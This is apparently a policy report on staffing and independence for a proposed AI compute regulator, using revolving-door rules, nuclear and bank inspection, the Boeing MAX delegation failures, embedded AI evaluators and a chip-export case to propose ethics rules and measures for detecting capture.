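| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety, US AI Safety Institute | Earlier a researcher at OpenAI, then at a non-profit | April 2024, into government |
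| Michael Kratsios | Director, White House science and technology office | Managing director, Scale AI | March 2025, into government |
| Paul Nakasone | Director, National Security Agency | Board member, OpenAI | June 2024, to industry |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director, US AI Safety Institute | Anthropic | 2025, to industry |
| Tarun Chhabra | Technology official, National Security Council | National security policy, Anthropic | 2025, to industry |
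| Lisa Monaco | US deputy attorney general | President of global affairs, Microsoft | 2025, to industry |
| Robin Colwell | Deputy director, White House economic council | Head of government affairs, Intel | Late 2025, to industry |
| Rishi Sunak | UK prime minister | Adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic | October 2025, to industry |

Some people hold government and industry posts at the same time. In June 2025 the US Army swore in senior executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir as part-time reserve officers, and they kept their company jobs.

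Politicians can also use these moves to punish their opponents. In September 2025 President Trump publicly demanded that Microsoft fire Monaco, who had served in the Biden administration. If officials expect a later government to punish the companies that hire them, they may try to please politicians as well as future employers.

Nobody in the table inspected data centres or licensed AI companies, because no such job existed. Most worked on policy or led an organisation. The table is therefore weak evidence of how an inspector would behave, but it shows that AI companies value government experience and that governments recruit from the industry. A compute regulator should expect many staff to move between it and the industry from its first year.

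### What US law restricts

US law mainly limits what former officials may do for a new employer and seldom stops them from taking the job. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments* describes the restrictions in section 207 of the federal criminal code. Former officials may never represent another party before the government on a specific case they worked on. For two years, they also may not do so on cases that were under their responsibility during their last year in office. Senior staff may not contact their former agency for one year, and cabinet secretaries face a two-year version of this ban.

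The law has large gaps for engineers. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* noted that a former official under the one-year ban can still advise a company behind the scenes. A former compute inspector could help a company prepare its declaration as long as someone else submitted it. Section 207 also has an exception for supplying scientific or technological information under procedures that the agency accepts. That exception is sensible for a research agency, but it could let a company send a former inspector to explain its training run to a compute regulator.

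The pay line is also a poor way to decide who counts as senior. It is 86.5% of a deputy cabinet secretary's salary, or about $197,000 in 2026, and it excludes bonuses and extra pay for working in expensive cities. A specialist paid the Vice President's rate of $292,300 would be over the line, but a colleague with the same power who is paid on the General Schedule would not. Managers could also keep someone below the line by paying part of their salary as a bonus. Congress should tie the restriction to the powers of the post instead.

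Section 208 bars serving officials from working on a matter that would affect their own financial interests or those of a spouse, a minor child or an organisation with which they are negotiating for a job. Separate ethics rules generally keep officials off cases involving a former employer for one year. But section 208 covers a potential employer only once job talks begin, and the patent examiners favoured firms that might have hired them.

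The White House can waive section 208 for its own staff. In 2025 it published waivers that allowed David Sacks, a venture investor and adviser to President Trump, to work on AI and cryptocurrency policy while keeping some related investments. Waivers can help recruit people who would otherwise turn down the job, but they would be riskier at a regulator that oversees five large companies, because almost every decision affects one of those companies.

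Presidents have added their own restrictions through ethics pledges. President Biden's pledge barred appointees from working on matters involving their former employers for two years and limited the behind-the-scenes help they could give lobbyists after leaving government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Rules for a compute regulator's staff would last longer if they were written into statute.

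### The British system after 2025

Britain asks more people to get advice before they take a job, but its penalties are weaker. Ministers and senior officials must apply under the Business Appointment Rules for any outside work within two years of leaving. They may have to wait before starting or accept conditions, which usually include a two-year ban on lobbying the government.

Until October 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments gave advice on jobs taken after leaving government. It could not punish anyone, and critics often called it toothless. The government abolished it and split its work between the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, who handles former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission, which handles the most senior officials. Departments still decide most other cases. Former ministers who seriously break the rules may now have to repay their severance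 pay.

Sunak's advice came days before the committee closed. The advice allowed him to work for Microsoft and Anthropic but barred him from lobbying the British government for them until two years after he left office. The conditions were public, which is an advantage over the American system, where an ethics officer's advice usually stays private.

The reform gave the advisory role to stronger bodies, but breaking the rules still carries no criminal penalty. Losing severance would do little to deter someone whom an AI company had offered several times as much. The system also focuses on leaders, so most technical staff at the AI Security Institute would go through their own department, which may want to stay on good terms with companies investing in Britain.

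### What each restriction would cost in recruits

Kalmenovitz and colleagues used their pay data to model how different policies would affect leniency and recruitment across federal agencies.

| Change in policy | Effect on leniency | Effect on the supply of recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the one-year restriction | +1.7% | +0.18% |
| Extend it to two years | −0.5% | −0.13% |
| Double the expected cost of being lenient, through closer monitoring | −50.2% | −4.1% |

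For the hypothetical regulator with 300 staff, a 0.13% fall would be less than one person, while 4.1% would be about 12. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, and "doubling the cost" of leniency is not something a manager can just order. A longer ban has little effect in the model partly because staff can avoid it by keeping their pay below the threshold. A ban tied to the post would be harder to avoid, so it would probably reduce leniency more and deter more applicants.

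Some evidence suggests that restrictions on later employment can affect who becomes a regulator. Kalmenovitz and colleagues cite a study by Law and Long of American states that restricted the jobs electricity regulators could take after leaving office. Industrial electricity prices fell temporarily, but household prices did not change. The regulators served shorter terms and had more trouble finding private-sector jobs, which may mean that the states attracted weaker candidates.

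Disclosure is the least burdensome rule for staff, because they can report their shares, past employers and talks about future jobs without giving anything up. Some will still dislike publishing their finances, so the regulator could publish the details for its leaders and keep those of junior staff confidential. Its ethics officers would need to understand the industry well enough to use the information. For example, they would need to know that Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, so someone who holds shares in either company also has an interest in Anthropic's success. Wei and colleagues suggest paying for AI training for ethics officers.

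Selling shares can cost recruits much more. The NRC keeps a list of companies whose shares many of its staff may not own, and a compute regulator could do the same. US tax law reduces this cost by letting officials postpone capital gains tax when they have to sell. Shares in private companies are harder to deal with because the owner may not be able to sell them, and recruits may lose unvested awards. The regulator could let an inspector keep unsellable shares for a fixed time and stay off that company's cases.

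The rule should not extend to ordinary index funds. If Nvidia makes up 7% of a fund, an inspector with $200,000 in it indirectly owns $14,000 of Nvidia shares. One inspection would barely change the value of those shares, and a ban would inconvenience applicants whose pensions are invested in index funds.

Requiring staff to stand aside from cases involving a former employer deters few applicants, but it reduces the staff time available for those cases. If 60 specialists came in equal numbers from five companies, 48 could still work on cases involving any one of them. A smaller team could struggle. If only three of its members had run large training jobs and two of them came from the same developer, the third would have to handle every difficult question about that developer.

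The SEC accountants suggest that one year is too short and three to five would be better. Toynbee's *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* adds that current rules mostly ignore indirect ties. These are common throughout AI, since developers rent compute from cloud companies that buy chips from Nvidia. Barring staff from reviewing any company to which they have an indirect tie would leave almost nobody to do the work. When a reviewer has such a tie, the regulator could add a second reviewer who has none.

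A cooling-off period that stops people from taking a job is the most expensive rule. A one-year ban without pay would cost a research engineer who could earn $315,000 at Anthropic at least that much. Special pay at the Vice President's rate raises the federal ceiling by $95,100 a year, so the ban would cancel out more than three years of that increase. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against using their results to justify such bans, because examiners may work harder when good jobs await them and talented people may not apply without that prospect.

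Paying people during the wait removes most of this loss. If 15 of the 60 specialists left each year, paying each of them for six months at $292,300 a year would cost about $2.2 million, or 1.5% of the invented regulator's budget. Some AI staff already accept similar terms. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind kept some British employees on paid leave for up to a year before they could join a competitor. The delay would also make an inspector's knowledge of rival companies less useful.

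Lobbying bans are a small burden on engineers, few of whom want to lobby, and a larger one on leaders, whose contacts are part of their value to an employer. The bans would do little to stop a reviewer from favoring a company in the hope of a technical job there, so they cannot replace the other rules.

### Rules graded by the power of the post

These rules are a rough proposal. The evidence supports stricter rules for people who make private technical decisions, but it is not precise enough to set an exact number of months.

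| Post | Company shares | Former employer's cases | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry clerks and support staff | Disclose them | Stand aside for one year | Keep company secrets, with no limit on jobs |
| Inspectors and technical reviewers | Sell them, with a fixed delay for unsellable shares | Stand aside for three years, then work with a second reviewer until year five | Six months' paid leave before joining a company they reviewed in their last two years |
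| Managers who approve declarations or order suspensions | Sell them, including a spouse's | Stand aside for five years | One year's paid leave before joining a registered company, and a two-year lobbying ban |
| Head of the agency and board members | Sell them before taking office, including a spouse's | No appointment within two years of working for a registered company, then stand aside for the rest of the five years | Two-year ban on working for a registered company, with the first year paid, and a five-year lobbying ban |

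The head of the agency has a separate entry rule because recusal works badly for that role. A head who came from company A, which has 40% of the capacity in the hypothetical example, would have to miss many of the regulator's most important decisions. A deputy would need full authority over those cases, and the head should not control that deputy's pay or promotion.

The rules for inspectors would need to cover consulting and unpaid advice as well as employment. Otherwise a company could hire a former inspector through a law firm, as many drug companies did with DEA officials. Inspectors should also have to report a company's approach about work before replying, and hand over that company's cases until they decline.

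Some waivers of these rules will be necessary, especially in the first year. A panel of career staff should approve each one, because if a minister could grant waivers alone, a company that wanted a friendly inspector would need to persuade only one person. The regulator should publish each waiver with the reason, the cases it covers and an expiry date.

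## On-site inspectors, borrowed experts and company data

Limits on later employment don't stop a company from influencing an inspector who never plans to leave. An inspector who works among a company's staff every day may come to share their view of which problems matter, and may need their goodwill to learn anything at all. A regulator can also depend on experts whose salaries the company still pays, or on figures that only the company can produce. All three can lead to information capture without a payment or a job offer. Nuclear, banking and aviation regulators have dealt with all three, and AI companies began letting outside evaluators into their offices in late 2026.

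### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The NRC stations at least two full-time inspectors at every operating nuclear plant, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The NRC's predecessor began the programme as a trial in 1974. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident sped up its expansion, and by 1981 every operating site had a resident inspector.

Resident inspectors usually live near the plant, so they meet its staff outside work. The NRC (2022) calls their objectivity essential, so it discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with plant staff or contractors. In 2022, it limited them to seven years at one plant. The NRC (2026) also requires each resident to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site.

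In September 2025 the commissioners voted to raise the limit to ten years. The commission's secretary, Carrie Safford (2025), attributed the change in *STAFF REQUIREMENTS* to continued difficulty in filling the posts. The commissioners also widened the pool of applicants and offered residents up to three years of full-time remote work at the end of a tour, so they would not have to move immediately. They asked staff to assess later how the changes affected recruitment and retention, but not how they affected objectivity. In July 2026 the NRC's (2026) inspection manual still listed a March 2025 version of the chapter on inspectors' objectivity, so the written procedures may not yet include the ten-year limit.

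NRC staff (1997) were already telling the commissioners that resident inspectors' average experience had fallen and that departures had risen in each of the previous four years. Each rotation also loses some knowledge of the plant, which the NRC tries to limit with a handover of about three months between the old and new inspectors.

Nobody seems to have measured how long a resident inspector can stay at a site before their judgement suffers, so there is little evidence for a limit of either seven or ten years. A compute regulator could reasonably set a shorter limit, because data centres change faster than reactors and old knowledge of a site is less useful. It should move inspectors between companies as well as between sites, because an inspector who went from one Google data centre to another would deal with many of the same managers.

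### Bank examiners who deferred to the banks

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York kept teams of examiners in the offices of the largest banks. After the 2008 crisis its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why the examiners had missed so much. Beim's 2009 report drew on interviews with about two dozen people, mostly from the New York Fed. It found that supervisors had deferred too much to the banks, which made them less forceful in looking for problems and following them up. It also found that staff were afraid to contradict their bosses and that seeking consensus weakened their findings. One manager told Beim that he had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

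The New York Fed did not charge the banks for supervision, so the deference cannot have come from fees, as it might have at Washington Mutual's supervisor. But Beim's interviews do not show how much of it came from working in the banks' offices, because he had no comparison group of examiners who worked elsewhere. Much of what he described was the New York Fed's own office culture, which could have led examiners to defer to the banks even if they had worked off-site.

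Replacing examiners can also weaken supervision, because they take their knowledge of the firm with them. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by its Chief Investment Office. The Federal Reserve's inspector general reported in 2014 that New York Fed staff had recommended a full examination of that office, but the examination never took place. The supervisory team then lost much of its knowledge of the office in a 2011 reorganisation. Together with Beim's report, this is a good argument for moving examiners regularly but not moving a whole team at once.

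### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on aircraft makers' own staff to check whether designs meet its rules. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work for the FAA while Boeing paid and managed them. The FAA office that oversaw them had a few dozen people. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that taking back all the work delegated to the industry would require roughly 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion.

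Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. An international panel of aviation regulators reported in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it properly, partly because Boeing had scattered the information across its documents and had not kept them up to date with design changes.

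The House transportation committee's September 2020 report described several cases in which Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf failed to tell the agency about safety problems. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not give the agency the test result. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of speaking up.

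Some inquiries blamed delegation, but a committee appointed by the transport secretary found in January 2020 that the system was appropriate and effective, while recommending improvements. The two views can be reconciled. Delegation gave the FAA expertise it could not have hired, but the agency kept too few of its own specialists to notice when the delegated staff left something out.

Congress changed the rules for delegation in December 2020. The FAA now approves the individuals who do delegated work on large aircraft and assigns its own advisers to them. It must review a company's assumptions about critical design features before delegating work on those features. The law also bars managers from interfering with delegated staff. In February 2024 an expert panel reported that Boeing's own change to its reporting lines had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could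 still punish delegated staff, who remained Boeing employees, through pay and layoff rankings.

In 2019, the FAA also stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. It partly reversed this in September 2025, when it and Boeing began issuing the certificates in alternating weeks. This lets the FAA keep comparing what its own inspectors and Boeing's find on similar aircraft. A compute regulator could copy this arrangement if it ever let companies certify their own declarations.

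Borrowed experts raise a milder form of the same problem. In 2013 a British parliamentary committee criticised the four biggest accounting firms for lending staff to the Treasury to help write tax law and then advising clients on how to use it. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, suggest that AI companies could lend technical staff to build shared testing tools. That seems acceptable if anyone can check the tools' code. It would be much riskier to let borrowed engineers decide how much recomputation is normal, because they would be setting a standard for their own employer and its rivals.

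### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, said it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets outsiders see more and report their conclusions. It also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require redactions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

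Three weeks later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Those redactions were extensive. METR says that Anthropic could remove any non-public information and took out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose that the assessment had been redacted, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

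METR also used its access to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An evaluator that had simply adopted the company's outlook would probably not have published that finding.

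OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The company allows them to publish but can redact confidential information and request delays, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In its September principles for assessors, OpenAI had already asked for time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

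| Arrangement | Length and access | What the company can hold back | What the evaluator can still disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people | Any non-public information, in the November assessments | That redactions occurred, and whether findings depended on them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Which access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |
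| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months for six people, within an agreed scope | Confidential information | The conditions and limits of its work |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest published terms for an embedded assessment. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the cost of computing and workspace. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes. The most serious restriction seems to be that Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, since the public has no other way to learn about them.

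Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its limits essential. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the programme fell short of the promise, but he welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to act.

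Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) argues in response, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, and close ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because a bank cannot choose its examiners or refuse to show them its records, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI can end their arrangements with evaluators.

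The AI evaluators are more open than bank examiners in that they publish their conclusions, while examiners' findings about individual banks are confidential by law. But when evaluators publish a conclusion without its evidence, readers have to trust them. Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of these risks is too young to rely on such trust, because outsiders cannot develop standards from private judgements. This is less of a problem for a compute regulator, since a chip count has a correct answer that a second team can check.

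### Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act

Nguyen and colleagues observe that companies now grant evaluators access at their own discretion, under confidentiality agreements and one release at a time. The SAFE AI Act could instead give its government evaluators a right of entry, so that a company could not end their access because it disliked a finding.

The evaluators would still spend every day among the company's staff, as the New York Fed's examiners did. The outline that Rep. Sara Jacobs's office announced includes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but the announcement does not mention rotation or who would decide what the evaluators may publish. The text could still address both.

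The NRC has a workable rule on publication. It normally makes its inspection reports public, and a company that wants to withhold commercial information from the public record must give reasons to the NRC, which then decides. With embedded AI evaluators, the company currently decides what to withhold, and the evaluators can only report that it made that decision.

### Counting the chips sold to Megaspeed

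Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, bought large quantities of Nvidia chips. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into whether the company broke export controls, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The investigation began in 2024, and officials carried out an in-person check at Megaspeed with local police in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). US authorities say Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month.

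The claim that Megaspeed's chips went to China remains an allegation, and *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026), an AFP story in The Express Tribune, reports it as one. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the US government was looking into the company. Nvidia said then that it had made its own inquiries and found no reason to believe anyone was diverting its products.

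Bloomberg later found that Megaspeed had imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cut-off, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. That figure did not depend on Nvidia, but it does not show where the chips are now or that Nvidia lied. Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers and distributors, so a customer could keep receiving them after Nvidia had closed its account.

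A registry that relied on Nvidia's records of its direct sales would show nothing for Megaspeed after June 2025. If all $787 million went on chips at $30,000 each, the registry would miss about 26,000 chips. By the same arithmetic as for the 100,000-chip data centre, those chips could perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, well above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. With their servers and cooling, they would draw roughly 40 megawatts, which an electricity supplier would notice.

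A regulator therefore needs several counts from people with different interests. Suppose it collects these for an invented operator:

| Source | Chips |
|---|---|
| Chip maker's and server makers' sales records | 90,000 |
| Customs records of imports | 98,000 |
| Estimate from electricity use | 80,000 to 100,000 |
| Inspectors' count on site | 88,000 |

The operator imported 8,000 more chips than its known suppliers sold it, so it probably has another supplier. Inspectors found 10,000 fewer chips than it imported, so some may be in storage, on lease or somewhere else. The electricity estimate is too rough to explain either gap, though it would reveal a hidden hall of 40,000 chips. Customs forms often give a value instead of a number of chips, and they don't cover chips that never crossed a border, so the regulator would have to check invoices too.

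Inspectors should pick entries from the registry and look for the chips, which reveals any that are missing. This check can't find unregistered chips, so they should also pick chips from the racks and look them up in the registry. They should choose the racks themselves, since a guide could easily steer them away from unregistered chips.

### The price of keeping a distance

These precautions would cost the hypothetical regulator about $11 million in the first year, or 7% of its budget. The estimate assumes that 40 of its 300 staff work on site, two at each of 20 large data centres and developers' offices, and that each inspector costs $300,000 a year, including overheads. The other unit costs are rough guesses.

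| Practice | How it would work | First-year cost ($ million) | Other cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Five-year limit, three-month handovers and a week a year elsewhere | 1.65 | Lost site knowledge |
| Mixed teams | Pair each inspector from the AI industry with one from another field | 1.0 for training | Slower inspections at first |
| Second reviewer off site | Repeat a fifth of the work without meeting the company | 2.4 | Delays and repeated questions |
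| Independent measurement | Ten people to count chips, plus meters and trade data | 5.0 | Disruption at the site |
| Publication without a company veto | Three people to handle secrets and objections | 0.9 | Some risk of leaking trade secrets or security flaws |

A larger but less visible drawback of rotation is the staff time lost while inspectors learn a new site. With a five-year limit, eight of the 40 inspectors would move each year. If each worked at half speed for the first six months, the regulator would lose two years of staff time annually, or 5% of its on-site effort. A ten-year limit would halve that loss. Staggering the moves within each pair matters more than the exact limit, because one inspector would then always know the site.

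Pairing people from different fields works only if both can follow the argument. An auditor who can't follow a conversation between a former Google engineer and current Google engineers contributes little beyond a signature. The auditor should lead on the count and the engineer on the training run, and each should have the right to report disagreements to headquarters without the other's approval.

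The second reviewer is the best protection against the deference Beim described, because that person has no daily relationship with the company to preserve. The reviewer should see the raw logs and measurements before reading the on-site team's conclusion, or the review may only confirm what colleagues have already decided. Companies will be annoyed at having to explain the same discrepancy twice, and sometimes the on-site team will be right because it knows something about the building that isn't in the logs.

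Publication needs some limits, because a report that gave the exact layout of a data centre or described an unpatched flaw could help a thief. The law could let a company ask for redactions within 14 days and request up to 90 days to fix a dangerous flaw before publication. The regulator would decide both requests, subject to appeal in court. It would also publish the number of redactions and say whether any affected its conclusions, as METR already does.

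## Checking whether the regulator has been captured

When a compute regulator accepts a company's explanation for missing compute, the company may have captured the regulator, or the explanation may be right. The regulator may also have too few inspectors, lack the legal power to investigate further, or be following a minister's orders. Outsiders see the same decision in every case, so someone needs access to the files behind it to find out the reason.

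### What an accuser has to show

Carpenter and Moss's definition makes capture hard to prove. An accuser has to say what the public interest required and show that policy moved away from it because of the industry's own intent and action. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a study of comments on AI rules, repeats a related warning from Carpenter that a rule's matching one group's wishes does not by itself establish capture.

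Critics who define the public interest after a decision can pick whichever version the regulator failed to serve. Congress could prevent some of these disputes by putting a measurable aim in the law, such as detecting any undeclared training run above 10²⁵ operations within 90 days. People might still think the aim was wrong, but they could agree on whether the regulator had met it.

A second team could independently decide a sample of the same cases to check whether decisions have drifted from that aim. One disagreement would not be enough, because the standard for capture requires a repeated or consistent shift. Showing that industry caused the shift is harder. The evidence might be a standard that a company drafted, a call to a manager just before a reversal, or job talks that an inspector did not report.

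Some of the best-known cases would be hard to prove by this standard. Washington Mutual's supervisor plainly failed the public, but the evidence that the bank caused this is circumstantial. Drug companies clearly tried to soften DEA enforcement, though they could argue that patients needed a reliable supply of painkillers. David Beim found that New York Fed examiners deferred to banks, but the banks may not have had to do anything to cause this, so his findings might not count as capture. That seems to be a weakness in the definition, because deferential supervision does the same damage whatever its cause.

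The right remedy still depends on the cause. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at CAISI had been asked to report informally to a White House office. (The story uses the centre's newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) The request threatens the centre's independence, but it is not evidence that AI companies wanted the change. Rotating inspectors or banning share ownership would not address this threat.

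### Seven measures to publish each year

No single number can prove capture, but a regulator could publish a few every year to help outsiders decide which files to examine.

| Measure | Data source | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payer concentration | Audited accounts | One company owns a large share of the chips |
| Share of staff findings that managers overrule | A case system that keeps every draft | New inspectors make mistakes, or their evidence would not hold up in court |
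| Share of discrepancies closed without a visit | Case files and travel records | Better remote data, or many trivial gaps |
| Penalties as a share of the legal maximum for proven violations | Enforcement records | Companies reported their own errors and fixed them quickly |
| Meetings by type of party | Published diaries of managers and inspectors | A licence review takes many meetings with the applicant |
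| Vacancies in specialist posts, and how long they last | Personnel records | Private pay rose, or security clearances took months |
| Next employers of staff who leave | Exit forms, checked against company announcements | Few other employers need the same skills |

Overruled findings and discrepancies closed without a visit deserve the most weight because they are closest to the decisions a company would want to influence. Managers could keep the number of overruled findings low by persuading staff not to record findings. An anonymous staff survey, like the one of Boeing's delegated employees, would help detect this.

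A discrepancy closed without a visit is more worrying if the regulator relied on the company's own count. Hashim and colleagues describe such a dispute from December 2026. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had told Bloomberg earlier in the year that he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed. Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged this at a hearing and afterwards accused him of lying to Congress. A regulator that had closed its file because of Huang's assurance would have to reopen it. The published measure should therefore separate cases the regulator settled with independent data from those it settled on the company's word.

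Measuring fines as a percentage of the legal maximum can also mislead, because the regulator decides which violations to pursue. The July FRONTIER Act allowed up to $1 million per violation per day, so a $3 million fine for a 30-day violation would be 10% of the $30 million maximum. The regulator could report a high percentage by punishing a few small offences heavily and dropping the serious cases before proving them.

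Meeting counts show who had access to a regulator, which is weaker evidence of capture than who had influence. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec examined the meetings federal agencies held before proposing the Volcker Rule, a limit on banks trading for their own profit. About nine in ten were with the financial industry and its lawyers. But the banks had more to explain than anyone else, and the resulting rule still restricted them. Officials' diaries can also miss important contacts. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported that many details of a new process between the White House and AI companies remained confidential.

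Written comments are easier to study than meetings, and they offer some reassurance. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence overall than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. They found little support for the idea that comments alone lead to information capture. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Their own analysis covers only public comments, so it doesn't show what a company tells an inspector on its premises.

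Vacancies are probably the hardest measure to interpret. *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reported in July that Chris Fall had left CAISI after three months and that nobody had given a reason. By November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Low pay, political pressure or a better offer could each explain an empty post, and an AI company might benefit from the vacancy without having caused it.

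Most of these measures rely on small numbers, so they can change substantially by chance. Suppose 15 specialists leave the invented regulator each year, and the number who join registered companies rises from five to eight. Even if nothing had changed, a gap at least that large would appear by chance nearly half the time. The regulator should publish several years of figures together and avoid treating a one-year change as a trend.

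### When two measures disagree

In its second year, the invented regulator closes 40% of discrepancies without a visit, up from 20% in its first. Its penalties rise from 10% to 30% of the legal maximum. The first change suggests that it has become more lenient and the second that it has become stricter.

| Second-year result | Company A | The other four companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrepancies | 60 | 100 | 160 |
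| Closed without a visit | 42 | 22 | 64 |
| Share closed without a visit | 70% | 22% | 40% |
| Fines | None | Several, mostly for late declarations | Several |

The two measures are easier to reconcile when each company is examined separately. The regulator has been gentle with A, its largest fee payer, and strict with A's competitors, a pattern that averages across all five companies would have hidden.

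There could still be an innocent explanation. A may have installed meters that send readings straight to the regulator, so staff can settle small gaps from their desks. To test this, a second team could reopen 20 of A's 42 closed files and 20 of the others' 22, using only raw measurements. If the team disagreed with one decision in each group, the meters would be a good explanation. If it disagreed with eight of A's and one of the others', the regulator would have moved away from the public interest in A's favour.

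Even that result would not show the cause. The checkers would need to know who closed the eight files and whom that person had spoken to. If a minister's office had asked for leniency to protect a planned data centre, the checkers would have to find out whether A had first asked the minister to intervene.

### Rules that are too strict, or that suit the largest companies

A regulator can fail the public by being too strict. Officials who approve something dangerous may face a hearing and lose their jobs, while hardly anyone notices when a useful product arrives two years late. Charging by the hour could make an agency even more cautious if it kept the money, though the NRC's hourly fees do not increase its budget.

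In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat tried to measure excessive caution by weighing the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. Drug trials usually allow a 2.5% chance of a false positive. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few treatments, they calculated that a limit of about 24% to 28% would serve patients better. For prostate cancer, they favoured 1.2% to 1.5%. By their estimates, one fixed rule was much too strict for some patients and slightly too lenient for others. A compute regulator could make the same mistake if it demanded equal certainty about a routine training run and one far larger than any before it.

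Strict rules may also help the largest companies. Philip Morris, which sold about half of America's cigarettes, supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under FDA regulation. Its rivals called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would make it harder to win customers from the leading brand. Many public health groups also supported the law. A company's support for regulation is therefore a reason to check who benefits, but it does not show that the regulation harms the public.

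Large companies can also gain from rules they did not write. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated. Google's relative share grew, apparently because websites kept the biggest supplier and dropped smaller ones.

In October 2025, President Trump's adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by pointing out that Anthropic had supported a California law whose main duties applied only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. In November 2026, Amodei proposed a federal law that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training, and Sacks called that plan regulatory capture too.

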